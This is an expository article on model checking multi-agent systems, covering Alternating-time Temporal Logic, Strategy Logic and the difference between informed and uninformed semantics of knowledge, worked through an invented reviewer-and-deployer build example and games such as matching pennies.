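# Verifying multi-agent AI systems when agents can or cannot see each other's policies

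## Games, policies and model checking

Model checking is an algorithmic method for deciding whether a model of a system satisfies a specification. The model is usually a finite graph of the situations the system can be in. The specification is a formula in a logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". Engineers apply model checking mostly to hardware designs and protocols, where one component's error may appear only after a long and unlikely sequence of events. Since the late 1990s, researchers have extended it to multi-agent systems, in which several components make their own choices and each may see only part of what happens.

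Whether a multi-agent system can fail depends on how its agents behave. A *policy* (called a "strategy" in the formal literature) is a rule that determines an agent's next action from everything that has happened so far, and a *policy profile* assigns one policy to each agent. Specifications can also mention what the agents know, and checking these requires assuming either that each agent knows the others' policies and draws conclusions from them (the *informed* semantics) or that it has only its own observations to go on (the *uninformed* semantics). This assumption is easy to make without noticing, but the same system can pass a check under one semantics and fail it under the other.

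### Positions, actions and histories

The standard model is the *concurrent game structure*, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman defined in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) for systems whose components interact with surroundings they do not control. It has a finite set of positions and a set of actions. At every position, the agents each pick one action at the same time. Their choices together form a *joint action*, and a transition function maps the position and the joint action to the next position. Each position is labelled with propositions, the basic facts that are true there, and one or more positions are initial. Turn-taking is the special case in which only one agent has more than one action available at each position.

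A *history* is a finite run of the system, written v₀ α₁ v₁ α₂ v₂ …, where the v's are positions and the α's are joint actions. A policy is a function from histories to actions. Once every agent has a policy, each initial position leads to exactly one infinite run.

These structures grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) measures their size, up to a logarithmic factor, as the number of positions times the number of joint actions, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions at every position. An algorithm that runs in time "linear in the size of the model" therefore takes time exponential in the number of agents.

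### A reviewer and a deployer

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A software build is either good or bad. A reviewer sees which, and either objects or stays silent. A deployer sees only the reviewer's action, then ships or holds the build. Neither agent controls the build's quality, so there are two initial positions.

| Stage | Positions | Who has a choice | Pairs the deployer cannot tell apart |
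|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | good/new, bad/new | Reviewer: object or stay silent | good/new and bad/new |
| After review | good/objected, bad/objected, good/silent, bad/silent | Deployer: ship or hold | good/objected and bad/objected; good/silent and bad/silent |
| After the decision | good/shipped, bad/shipped, good/held, bad/held | Nobody | good/shipped and bad/shipped; good/held and bad/held |

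An agent without a choice has the single action "wait", and each of the last four positions loops back to itself. The propositions are *good*, *objected*, *silent*, *shipped* and *held*, each true at the positions whose names contain the word. The abbreviation *right* stands for "good and shipped, or not good and held".

The last column of the table gives the deployer's *observation relation*, the pairs of positions that look the same to it. (Every position also looks the same as itself.) The reviewer can tell all ten positions apart. Observation relations can cover actions too, but here both agents see every action, which the literature calls *public actions*. The quality of the build is still hidden from the deployer. The model also has *hierarchical information*, which means the agents can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as the one before. The order here is deployer,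 then reviewer. Some questions that no algorithm can answer in general become answerable when one of these two properties holds.

### Acting on what one has seen

An agent cannot react to a difference it does not observe. A policy σ is *uniform* for an agent if it prescribes the same action, σ(h) = σ(h′), after any two histories h and h′ that the agent cannot tell apart. The deployer chooses between shipping and holding at four positions, so it has 16 possible policies, of which four are uniform: always ship, always hold, ship only on silence, and ship only on objection.

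Which histories look the same to an agent depends on its memory. Under *perfect recall* an agent remembers everything it has observed. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* (2021) gives the usual "synchronous" definition, in which agents also keep count of the steps. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have equal length and the agent cannot tell them apart at any step, in either the position or the joint action. A *memoryless* policy depends only on what the agent observes at the current position. In the example, the last four positions no longer record whether the reviewer objected, so only a deployer with perfect recall still remembers. If there were a third round in which the deployer could withdraw a build, a memoryless deployer could not base that decision on the earlier objection.

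Berthon and colleagues define histories as sequences of positions without the actions, so an agent may not remember even its own actions. They note that this doesn't affect whether winning policies exist, but it does matter for some finer notions of equilibrium. Storing the last joint action in the position solves the problem. The example does this for the reviewer's action, which is why it has the positions "good/objected" and "good/silent" instead of a single position "good/reviewed". With the single position, a memoryless deployer could not respond to what the reviewer did.

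"Always ship" gives the right result if the build is good, and "always hold" does if it is bad. Both policies are uniform, but the deployer cannot know which to pick. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) distinguishes weak uniformity, which requires only a uniform policy that works from the actual starting point, from strong uniformity, which requires one policy that works from every starting point the agent might be in. The strong reading is the sensible one for the reviewer and the deployer, and it applies in everything below. A profile achieves a goal only if the goal holds both on the run that starts with a good build and on the run that starts with a bad one.

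### Formulas about time and knowledge

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. It adds these operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X *objected* ("next"): at the next position, the reviewer has objected.
- (¬*shipped*) U (*objected* ∨ *silent*) ("until"): a review takes place at some point, and nothing ships before it.
- F *right* ("eventually"): at some point a good build has shipped or the deployer has held a bad one.
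- G ¬(*shipped* ∧ ¬*good*) ("always"): no bad build ever ships.

Strictly, only X and U are needed. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

With the knowledge operator K, the formula K_a φ ("agent a knows that φ") is true after a history when φ is true after every history that a considers possible. Suppose the build is good and the reviewer stays silent. Then K_reviewer *good* and K_deployer *silent* are both true. Whether K_deployer *good* is true depends on what "considers possible" means. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) traces this ambiguity through the literature. If what the deployer considers possible depends only on its observations, a bad build with a silent reviewer remains possible, so the formula is false. If the deployer also knows that the reviewer objects to every bad build, it can rule that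 case out, and the formula is true.

### What a coalition can ensure

Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues introduced along with their model, adds operators for ability, which the operators above do not express. It has an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for each set A of agents, or coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in A have policies that guarantee φ whatever the other agents do. In ATL itself, φ has a single temporal operator at the front. The extension ATL* allows φ to be any LTL formula.

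One formula about the example is

⟨⟨reviewer, deployer⟩⟩ F *right*

and it is true: let the reviewer object exactly to bad builds and the deployer ship on silence. Other coalitions do less well. The deployer alone can ensure that no bad build ever ships, by holding everything. The reviewer alone cannot, since the deployer is free to ignore objections. And ⟨⟨deployer⟩⟩ F *right* is false. If the reviewer stays silent whatever it sees, the deployer would have to ship at good/silent and hold at bad/silent, and no uniform policy does both. Give the deployer sight of the build and the formula becomes true.

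Researchers disagree about whether that last formula should be allowed. When agents have incomplete information, Alur and colleagues accept a formula only if the agents in the coalition can observe the facts in their goal; otherwise, they say, the requirement "makes no sense". They would rule this formula out because the deployer cannot observe *good*. Berthon and colleagues allow such goals because a program's behaviour may enforce a property even if the program cannot tell that it does. The second position is more useful for verification, because whoever runs the deployment pipeline wants bad builds not to ship, whether or not the deploying component can recognise one.

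A true coalition formula also guarantees only that a matching pair of policies exists, not that two separate agents would pick the same pair. Two of the possible profiles achieve F *right*. In one, the reviewer objects to bad builds and the deployer ships on silence. In the other, the reviewer objects to good builds and the deployer ships on objection. If the reviewer follows the first convention and the deployer the second, the deployer ships every bad build and holds every good one.

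### Why policies need names

Policies are implicit in ATL. One can state that a coalition has good policies, but one cannot refer to a policy again, for instance to ask what happens if one agent keeps its policy while the other switches. Expressing a *Nash equilibrium* requires this, because it is a policy profile in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) recount in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* that earlier logics could handle agents that were strictly opposed or strictly cooperative, and that the wish to express equilibria led them to a logic in which one can quantify over policies explicitly.

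They first defined Strategy Logic in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents acting at once. Their version adds two things to LTL. Quantifiers range over policies: ∃x ("there is a policy x") and ∀y ("for every policy y"). A *binding* (a, x) assigns policy x to agent a. The claim that the reviewer can keep bad builds from shipping becomes

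∃x ∀y (reviewer, x)(deployer, y) G ¬(*shipped* ∧ ¬*good*)

which is false, like its ATL counterpart. Because quantifying and binding are separate steps, one variable can serve two agents, as when a system runs two copies of the same reviewer. An agent can also switch to a new policy partway through a run.

The separation causes a problem when agents see different things, because ∃x introduces a policy before anything determines whose observations it must respect. Berthon and colleagues solve this by attaching an observation relation to the quantifier, which then means "there is a policy x based on observation o". In the formulas here, the reviewer's policies are uniform for the reviewer and the deployer's are uniform for the deployer.

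Now the equilibrium. Write R(x, y) for "the reviewer's goal holds when the reviewer follows x and the deployer follows y", which abbreviates a pair of bindings followed by the goal, and D(x, y) likewise for the deployer's goal. The formula

∃x ∃y [ ∀x′ (R(x′, y) → R(x, y)) ∧ ∀y′ (D(x, y′) → D(x, y)) ]

means that a Nash equilibrium exists. If any other policy x′ would achieve the reviewer's goal against y, then x already does, and the same goes for the deployer. The variable y has to appear on both sides of the first arrow. ATL has no way to write that.

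Suppose the reviewer wants no bad build to ship, and the deployer only wants to ship. "Object to bad builds, ship on silence" is then not an equilibrium, because the deployer does better by always shipping. The deployer can always get its way like this, so the bad build ships in every equilibrium. If the deployer's goal is instead F *right*, the same profile is an equilibrium in which both agents get what they want. There is also an equilibrium in which the reviewer never objects and the deployer always holds. The reviewer gets what it wants, and the deployer cannot improve because the reviewer's silence gives it no information about the build. Good builds then never ship, and neither agent can fix this alone.

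All the policies so far are deterministic. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that this is too restrictive when agents move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, because equilibria that exist with randomised policies can disappear. However, if randomisation is allowed in general, no algorithm can answer basic questions about equilibria. Most results on Strategy Logic therefore concern deterministic policies and may not hold for agents that sample their actions.

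### Checking a profile and asking whether one exists

A model checker can check whether a given policy profile meets a specification, or decide whether any profile that meets it exists. Both tasks are trivial in the example, because four reviewer policies and four deployer policies make only 16 profiles, each with two short runs. Two of the 16 achieve F *right*. In larger systems the two tasks differ in difficulty, and describing by how much requires some terms from complexity theory.

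A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm can exist. *PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may be exponential. *EXPTIME* is the class of problems solvable in time 2^p(n), where n is the input size and p is a polynomial. *2EXPTIME*, or doubly exponential time, raises the bound to 2^(2^p(n)). A problem is *non-elementary* if no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to solve it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

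Checking a given policy profile is easier than deciding whether a suitable one exists, because the agents have no choices left to make. The policies must be in finite form, such as programs with bounded memory. Combining them with the game structure gives a closed system, which runs by itself, so ordinary model checking applies. Alur and colleagues compare such systems with open ones, which make choices against an environment. Model checking ATL*, which can express rich temporal goals, is PSPACE-complete on closed systems and 2EXPTIME-complete on open ones. For plain ATL with full information, even the open case takes only time proportional to the size of the structure times the length of the formula. Deciding existence becomes hard when goals are rich or information is limited.

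Plain ATL takes little computation to check because an algorithm can work backwards from the goal, collecting the positions from which the coalition can force the next step into the set found so far. It can choose the best action at each position separately. This method fails when agents have limited information. The deployer should ship at good/silent and hold at bad/silent, but it must do the same at both, and which choice does less harm depends on what the reviewer does at two other positions. The algorithm therefore has to consider whole policies, and there are a great many of them. An agent that receives one yes-or-no signal per round can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different signal sequences after ten rounds, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of choosing between two actions in that round alone. Berthon and colleagues cite a result of John Reif for the simplest case, in which one player tries to reach a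 target against an opponent. Deciding whether a winning policy exists takes polynomial time with full information but is EXPTIME-complete with partial information. For several cooperating agents with perfect recall and different observations, the problem is undecidable in general.

Strategy Logic's expressiveness makes it hard to model check even when every agent sees everything. Mogavero and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable but non-elementary, because each alternation between "there is a policy" and "for every policy" can add another exponential. This growth is in the length of the formula, and the running time stays polynomial in the size of the model. Formulas that people want to check tend to have few alternations. The equilibrium formula has one, and Chatterjee and colleagues showed that model checking the one-alternation fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for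 ATL*. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) gives the same complexity for three related questions when the agents have LTL goals: whether an equilibrium exists, whether some equilibrium satisfies a given specification, and whether all of them do. In the example with the ship-at-any-cost deployer, an equilibrium exists but none satisfies "no bad build ever ships".

Verification can be hard even when the checker is given the policy profile. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) observes that computing equilibria from scratch is often infeasible, and studies how hard it is to verify a proposed profile. In its probabilistic setting, verifying a Nash equilibrium is still EXPTIME-complete. Verifying a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must remain an equilibrium after every history and seems more demanding, is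 in PSPACE. A claim like "no bad build ships under this profile" concerns only the runs that the profile produces. To confirm an equilibrium, the checker must also rule out every profitable deviation, which again requires a search over policies.

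## Two meanings of knowledge

Claims about knowledge, like claims about equilibrium, concern more than the runs that a policy profile produces. An agent knows something only if it can rule out every history in which that thing is false, including histories that never took place. Which histories it can rule out depends on whether the semantics is uninformed or informed, terms that come from Maubert and Murano.

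### Which histories count

Take a policy profile, a history h that the profile produces, and an agent a with perfect recall.

- *Uninformed semantics*: K_a φ is true after h if φ is true after every history that a cannot tell apart from h.
- *Informed semantics*: K_a φ is true after h if φ is true after every history that a cannot tell apart from h and that follows the policies a knows.

A history v₀ α₁ v₁ … αₙ vₙ *follows* agent b's policy if b's part of each joint action αᵢ₊₁ is the action that the policy prescribes after v₀ α₁ … vᵢ. "Informed" usually means that every agent knows the whole profile, although a model can also list whose policies each agent knows. Even an agent that knows the whole profile cannot learn directly from it facts that no policy determines, such as the quality of the build.

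### One profile under both semantics

Suppose the reviewer objects exactly to bad builds and the deployer ships on silence. The build is good, and the reviewer stays silent. Two histories fit what the deployer has observed:

1. good/new, (stay silent, wait), good/silent
2. bad/new, (stay silent, wait), bad/silent

The history that starts at bad/new violates the reviewer's policy. The uninformed semantics still counts it as possible, so K_deployer *good* is false, while the informed semantics rules it out, making K_deployer *good* true. The two semantics agree before the review because nobody has acted yet. At that point good/new and bad/new both follow every policy, so the deployer does not know the build's quality under either definition.

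Here are three specifications for this profile, each checked on both starting positions:

| Specification | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| No bad build ever ships: G ¬(*shipped* ∧ ¬*good*) | true | true |
| The deployer ships only builds it knows to be good: G (*shipped* → K_deployer *good*) | false | true |
| The deployer never knows that a build is bad: G ¬K_deployer ¬*good* | true | false |

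For a fixed profile, the choice of semantics can affect only properties that mention knowledge. It doesn't affect a purely temporal property such as "no bad build ever ships", because the profile fixes one run for each starting position, and an LTL formula is true or false of a run regardless of what anyone knows. The informed semantics rules out more histories, which makes a specification easier to satisfy when it requires an agent to know a fact and harder to satisfy when it requires the agent not to know it. A protocol may therefore pass a secrecy check under the uninformed semantics and still leak, because that check ignores what an eavesdropper could infer from reading the protocol's documentation.

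Of the 16 profiles, six satisfy "ship only when you know the build is good" under the uninformed semantics, and in all six nothing ever ships. Under this semantics, the deployer's observations never rule out a bad build, so any shipment violates the specification. Eight profiles satisfy it under the informed semantics, including the two from the previous section that achieve F *right*, which are the two additional ones.

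These eight are also exactly the profiles under which no bad build ships. If a profile never ships a bad build, then the build is good in every history that follows the profile and contains a shipment. The deployer sees its own shipment and knows the profile, so it knows the build is good. Under the informed semantics, the knowledge requirement therefore adds nothing to the safety requirement here. If the purpose of writing "ship only when you know" is to make the deployer have its own evidence, and not just a well-behaved reviewer, then the specification needs the uninformed semantics and, in this system, a deployer that can see more.

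### How the split went unnoticed

Neither definition was originally chosen over the other. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators to ATL in the early 2000s to create Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic (ATEL). As Jamroga and Ågotnes present ATEL in *Constructive Knowledge*, K_a φ is true at a position if φ is true at every position that agent a cannot tell apart from it. This definition does not mention policies, because ATL has no names for them. In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, Belardinelli (2014) used the same definition in a version of Strategy Logic, where policies do have names. Maubert and Murano report that every epistemic extension of ATL and Strategy Logic they know of uses the uninformed semantics.

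Researchers in distributed synthesis instead wanted to construct programs from specifications such as "send an acknowledgement as soon as you know that the message has been received". Van der Meyden and Vardi's *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013), the full version of a 1998 conference paper, defines the system that a profile generates as the set of all runs in which every agent follows its policy, and then lets K range over the histories in that system. It doesn't need to assume that agents know each other's policies, because the system contains no histories that violate those policies. Van der Meyden and Wilke used the same definition in 2005 for systems with several agents.

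According to Maubert and Murano, Bernd Puchala noticed in 2010 that this work on synthesis relies on the informed semantics, and they found only one other paper that discusses both semantics. Three years after their paper, *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* still found that most works adopt one semantics without mentioning it. The choice matters because some synthesis problems are solvable under one semantics and undecidable under the other.

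The same 2021 paper points out that the usual uninformed definition is also flawed, because it lets the history vary but keeps the policy profile fixed. This makes no difference for facts about the past and present, but it gives agents knowledge about the future that they should not have. The paper's example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly place a coin heads or tails up. Under the usual definition, player 1 knows before anyone has moved whether the coins will match, even though she is not supposed to know the other player's policy.

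Under the usual definition, the deployer can lose knowledge by observing something, even though it has perfect recall. Before the review, it considers good/new and bad/new possible. Under the actual profile, no bad build ever ships from either, so "the deployer knows that no bad build will ever ship" is true. After the reviewer stays silent, the deployer considers bad/silent possible. A bad build does ship from there under the actual profile, so the claim becomes false. The definition is therefore safe for claims like K_deployer *good* but not for claims about what the agents are going to do. Puchala's version of the uninformed semantics avoids the problem by considering every possible continuation of the game. Maubert and Murano avoid it in their decidability result by not letting K apply to the consequences of policies chosen outside the scope of K.

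### Relying on a policy without knowing it

"Ship on silence" can be part of a successful profile even if the deployer does not know the reviewer's policy, because relying on a policy is different from knowing it. *Synthesis of Winning Strategies for Interaction under Partial Information* (Puchala, 2013), a doctoral thesis, draws this distinction and admits that its earlier chapters repeatedly suggested that every player knows all the others' policies. To construct a successful profile, a designer only has to make sure that each policy does well on histories in which everybody follows the profile. What the deployer would do after a bad build and an improper silence does not affect the result. The deployer can rely on the reviewer's policy in this sense without knowing the policy, or anything at all, since a controller, as Puchala puts it, "just sends and receives signals".

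In his example, two players want to reach a goal. Player 2 moves left or right, and player 1, who cannot see which, must then pick the action that suits the side they are on. They succeed if player 2 always goes left and player 1 always picks the action for the left. But whether player 1 knows that they are on the left depends on the semantics.

Winning conditions raise a similar issue. Some histories already settle whether the players win or lose. A player choosing a policy can ignore such a history because nothing it does afterwards matters, but Puchala thinks it would be unreasonable to say that the player knows the history did not happen. When designing policies, we can also safely ignore histories that violate the profile, but ignoring them when evaluating K is an assumption about the agents.

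Watching another agent act does not reveal its policy either. In the example, both agents see every action, yet the reviewer's silence is compatible with three of its four policies: never object, object to bad builds, and object to good builds. The deployer would also have to see the build to learn which one the reviewer follows. Puchala illustrates this with a game in which player 2 chooses between two actions at two positions and player 1 sees the action but not the position. A model with public actions therefore does not automatically have known policies.

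The right semantics depends on how the agents got their policies. Partners who can communicate may tell each other their policies in advance, while many distributed components receive only their own. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* mentions the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players who know how their partners choose moves can infer information from those moves. The informed deployer draws inferences from the reviewer's silence in the same way.

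### An agent's own policy

Taken literally, the uninformed semantics implies that agents do not know even their own policies. An agent considers every history that fits its observations to be possible. If it does not observe its own actions, these include histories in which it acted against its policy. Maubert and Murano consider this appropriate for an agent that executes its policy step by step and cannot look up what the policy would have prescribed in other circumstances. It seems too pessimistic for most other agents.

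An example from van der Meyden and Vardi shows how much an agent can learn from its own policy. An agent controls a switch that it cannot see. It sees only a light, which is always off when the switch is off but may also be off when the switch is on. At each step the agent can toggle the switch or do nothing. If it does nothing while the switch is on, the switch may turn itself off. The specification requires the agent to know at all times whether the switch is on. If the switch starts in the on position, a policy of toggling at every step satisfies this requirement. The switch then alternates between on and off, so the agent can count its observations and know that the switch is on when the count is odd and off when it is even.

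This works because the authors use the informed semantics. In their model the agent observes the light but not its own actions. After the first toggle, the switch and the light are off. Under the uninformed semantics, the agent also considers a history in which it did nothing, the switch stayed on and the light was faulty, so it does not know the position of the switch. If the agent remembers that it toggled, however, it can rule this history out without any reference to its policy. (If the switch may start in either position, no policy satisfies the specification. When the light is off at the start, the agent has not yet had a chance to influence anything.)

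This holds in general. Puchala observed, and Maubert and Murano spell out, that for an agent with perfect recall, remembering its own actions is equivalent to knowing its own policy. Let σ be agent a's policy, let h be a history that follows σ, and let h′ be a history that a cannot tell apart from h, where a's observations include its own actions. At any step along the way:

1. Agent a has perfect recall, so it could not tell the two histories apart up to this step either.
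2. The policy σ is uniform, so it prescribes the same action after both.
3. In h, agent a took that action, because h follows σ.
4. Agent a remembers its own actions, so it took the same action in h′ as in h.

So h′ follows σ too. Every history that fits the agent's observations already agrees with its policy, so telling the agent its policy would not eliminate any of them.

The argument holds only if the agent has synchronous perfect recall, follows a uniform policy, and can tell any two of its own actions apart. The agent must also keep the same policy and the same powers of observation throughout. Maubert and Murano leave open what happens when agents can switch policies or gain and lose sensors during a run.

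The reviewer and deployer example shows what goes wrong without perfect recall. Suppose the deployer follows "ship on silence" and remembers only what it observes at the current position. After shipping, it sees that it has shipped but has forgotten whether the reviewer objected. If it knows its own policy, it can infer that the reviewer stayed silent. If it doesn't, it can't infer this from having shipped, because it might have shipped despite an objection.

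The same four-step argument can fail for another agent's policy. The reviewer's policy depends on the quality of the build, which the deployer cannot see, so step 2 fails when σ is the reviewer's policy and a is the deployer. If a observes b's actions and everything that b observes, step 2 holds, and a learns nothing new about the past from being told b's policy. The informed semantics therefore adds to a's knowledge of past events only when b has seen or done something that a has not observed.

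When histories contain only positions, the position must again store the last joint action, and each agent must see its own action in it. Maubert and Murano note that the resulting system has hierarchical information only if the better-informed agents also observe all the actions of the less-informed ones.

### Knowing that a policy exists and knowing which one

So far, the policies were fixed and the question was what an agent knows about the world. One can also ask what an agent knows about its options. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber standing in front of a safe whose code the banker has set to 23087. The uniform policy "type 23087" opens the safe, and the robber knows that some such policy exists because every possible code has one. But he doesn't know which policy it is, and a wrong code locks him in the vault. He has what philosophers call *de dicto* knowledge, that something of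 a certain kind exists, but lacks *de re* knowledge, which is knowledge of the particular thing.

Jamroga and van der Hoek used this distinction in 2004 to separate four levels of ability, from strongest to weakest:

- The agent has a uniform policy that achieves the goal and knows which one it is.
- The agent knows that it has such a policy, but not which one it is.
- The agent has such a policy but may not know that it does.
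- Some behaviour of the agent would achieve the goal, but perhaps no uniform policy produces that behaviour.

Each level implies the ones below it. Jamroga and Ågotnes argue that ATEL can express only the weakest. In ATEL, "type whatever the code is" counts as a policy, so the robber counts as able to open the safe and as knowing that he can. Requiring uniform policies does not fully solve the problem. In their formal model, which has only two codes, the robber has no uniform policy for opening the safe until the banker sets the code. He then has one, although he has learned nothing about the code.

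Their remedy is an operator for *constructive knowledge*. The name comes from constructive mathematics, in which proving that an object exists requires producing it. Ordinary K separately checks each position the agent considers possible, so a different policy may succeed from each one. The constructive operator collects these positions into a set and requires one policy that succeeds from all of them. To make this possible, the logic evaluates formulas at sets of positions instead of single positions.

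Strategy Logic can express the distinction through the order of "knows" and "there is a policy". Belardinelli illustrates this with a game in which A secretly chooses 0 or 1, B then chooses 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. After A's move, "B knows that there is a policy with which B wins" is true. "There is a policy with which B knows that B wins" is supposed to be false, because B doesn't know what A chose. But this requires uniform policies, and Belardinelli's definition lets policies depend on the full state of the game, including A's secret number. B therefore has a policy of choosing the number A didn't choose, which makes the second sentence true as well.

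For the deployer, the choice of semantics can decide which kind of knowledge it has. Suppose again that the reviewer objects exactly to bad builds and has just stayed silent. The formula

K_deployer ∃y (deployer, y) F *right*

is true under both semantics, since shipping is right for a good build and holding is right for a bad one. With the quantifier in front,

∃y K_deployer (deployer, y) F *right*

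requires a single uniform policy that gives the right result in every history the deployer considers possible. Under the uninformed semantics there is none, because good/silent and bad/silent call for different actions. Under the informed semantics only good/silent remains, and "ship" works. Knowing the reviewer's policy turns the deployer's *de dicto* knowledge into *de re* knowledge.

For groups, a definition must also specify who has to know the successful profile. Jamroga and Ågotnes give several possibilities. A gang of robbers that can talk beforehand may pool its information to find a plan. A company may hire consultants to find one. The consultants must then know that the plan works, but the employees only have to be able to carry it out. Agents that must coordinate without communicating need much more, ideally *common knowledge* of the plan, meaning that everyone knows it works,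 everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

Their example of the gap is a card game between two robots. The deck contains an ace, a king and a queen, and each robot sees only its own card. The ace beats both other cards and the king beats the queen. Robot a can keep its card or swap it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b can leave the ranking alone or change it so that the queen beats the ace. Both want a to end up with the better card. Suppose a has the ace and b the queen. The plan "keep the card, leave the ranking" then works in every deal that either robot considers possible, so each robot knows that it works.

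The agents still lack common knowledge of it. For all a knows, b holds the king. If b held the king, b would have to consider it possible that a held the queen. And if a held the queen, a could not tell whether b had the king, in which case a must swap, or the ace, in which case a must keep its card. No uniform policy for a works for all these deals.

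## Stating in the model whose policy each agent knows

A deployer may have read the reviewer's documentation while the reviewer knows nothing about the deployer. For such a system, the informed semantics gives the reviewer too much knowledge and the uninformed semantics gives the deployer too little. In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies*, Belardinelli, Knight and four colleagues therefore make this knowledge part of the model. Besides positions, actions and observation relations, their concurrent game structure contains a set A_a for each agent a, which lists the agents whose policies a knows. Putting every agent in every set gives the informed semantics, and leaving all the sets empty gives the uninformed one. A model can also describe intermediate cases, such as two agents that have privately told each other their policies. Agent a knows its own policy only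 if the modeller includes a in A_a.

### Varying the history and the policies

An *assignment* χ gives a policy to every agent and a value to every policy variable in the formula. The definition of knowledge uses two relations, one between histories and one between assignments:

- ρ ∼_a^χ ρ′ if agent a cannot tell the histories ρ and ρ′ apart by observation, and both follow the policies that χ gives to the agents in A_a.
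- χ ∼_a χ′ if χ and χ′ give the same policy to every agent in A_a and the same value to every variable.

The formula K_a φ is true after history ρ under assignment χ if φ is true after ρ′ under χ′, for every assignment χ′ with χ ∼_a χ′ and every history ρ′ with ρ ∼_a^χ′ ρ′. The relation on histories rules out those that contradict the policies a knows, as the informed semantics does. The relation on assignments, which is new, leaves open what agents with unknown policies will do.

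A very small game shows why the second relation is necessary. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, describe two agents, a and b, who can both see everything. Only a has a choice. One of its actions leads to a position where p is true and the other to a position where q is true. Suppose that a's policy is to take the first. Before a moves there is just one history, so the relation on histories has nothing to remove. Agent b knows that p will be true next if it knows a's policy. If it doesn't, it also considers an assignment in which a takes the other action, and K_b X p is false. Agent b still knows that p or q will be true next, because the structure of the game is background knowledge for everyone. (In this logic, which generalises the sets A_a, agents always know their own policies.)

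The definition does not require the policies in χ′ to be uniform, so a may consider policies that the other agents could not follow. This makes no difference to LTL claims, because under synchronous perfect recall a policy that only counts steps is always uniform, and for any single run there is such a policy that reproduces it.

### Matching pennies

The 2021 paper illustrates the definition with matching pennies. Player 1 moves first, leading to position H or T. Player 2's move then leads to HH, HT, TH or TT, where the first letter is player 1's coin. The proposition m ("the coins match") is true at HH and TT. Each player sees only their own coin, so player 1 cannot tell HH from HT or TH from TT, and player 2 cannot tell H from T, HH from TH, or HT from TT.

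Does player 1 know at the end whether the coins match? The formula is

∀s₁ ∀s₂ (1, s₁)(2, s₂) XX (K₁ m ∨ K₁ ¬m)

and it covers every pair of policies. Suppose that both players play heads. The run passes through H to HH, and player 1 cannot tell this history from the one that ends at HT. If she does not know player 2's policy, she considers both possible. The coins match in one and differ in the other, so the formula is false. If A₁ contains player 2, the history that ends at HT contradicts player 2's policy, and only the true one remains. The other three outcomes work the same way, so the formula is true. Whether player 1 knows her own policy makes no difference, because she has seen her own coin.

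Moving the knowledge operators to the front gives the question whether she knows beforehand:

∀s₁ ∀s₂ (1, s₁)(2, s₂) (K₁ XX m ∨ K₁ XX ¬m)

At the start there is again only one history, so only the assignments matter. If player 1 knows both policies, she considers only the actual assignment, which determines the outcome. If she doesn't know a player's policy, she also considers an assignment in which that player places the other side up, which reverses the result. This applies even in the odd case where she knows player 2's policy but not her own.

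| Policies that player 1 knows | Knows afterwards whether the coins match | Knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Only her own | no | no |
| Only player 2's | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes |
| Earlier epistemic versions of Strategy Logic | no | yes |

The last row shows the inconsistency that the paper found. Earlier definitions, including the one Maubert and Murano used, vary the history but not the assignment, so they treat the past as if player 1 knew nobody's policy and the future as if she knew everybody's. No choice of A₁ produces this combination of answers. Under these definitions, a player with perfect recall knows at the start whether the coins will match, but no longer knows it once they are on the table.

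Quantifying over assignments prevents this kind of forgetting in general. Suppose agent a knows that an LTL formula φ will be true at the next step. One step later, a considers some history ρ′ and some assignment χ′ possible. Before that step, a already considered possible the history ρ′ without its last step, together with an assignment that produces exactly that step and otherwise agrees with χ′. This assignment was possible because the agents whose policies a knows took the step in accordance with those policies, and the definition leaves the other agents free to do anything. Since a knew that φ would be true at the next step, φ is true after ρ′ under χ′.

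The repair also corrects the result for the deployer. Under the earlier definition, the deployer lost knowledge by observing the reviewer's silence, but under the repaired one, a deployer that knows only the reviewer's policy gains knowledge from it. Suppose the reviewer objects to all bad builds and no others, and the deployer ships if the reviewer is silent. Before the review, the deployer must know both policies to know that no bad build will ever ship. If it knows only the reviewer's, it can't rule out that it will itself ignore an objection. After the reviewer stays silent, knowing the reviewer's policy is enough, because the build must be good and the deployer therefore can't ship a bad one.

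### Which policies an informed agent can follow

Knowing another agent's policy also changes what an agent can achieve. The paper's third formula about matching pennies means that player 2 has a policy that makes the coins match whatever player 1 does:

∃s₂ ∀s₁ ⟨2, s₂⟩ [1, s₁] XX m

Under the ordinary definition of uniformity, the formula is false. Player 2 cannot tell H from T and must do the same at both, so a policy that matches heads fails against tails. Now suppose that player 2 knows player 1's policy, and let s₂ be "heads at H, tails at T". If player 1's policy is to play heads, player 2 can rule out any history that reaches T, so there is no second history after which s₂ would have to prescribe the same action. The same holds with heads and tails exchanged. So s₂ is uniform relative to what player 2 knows, and the formula is true.

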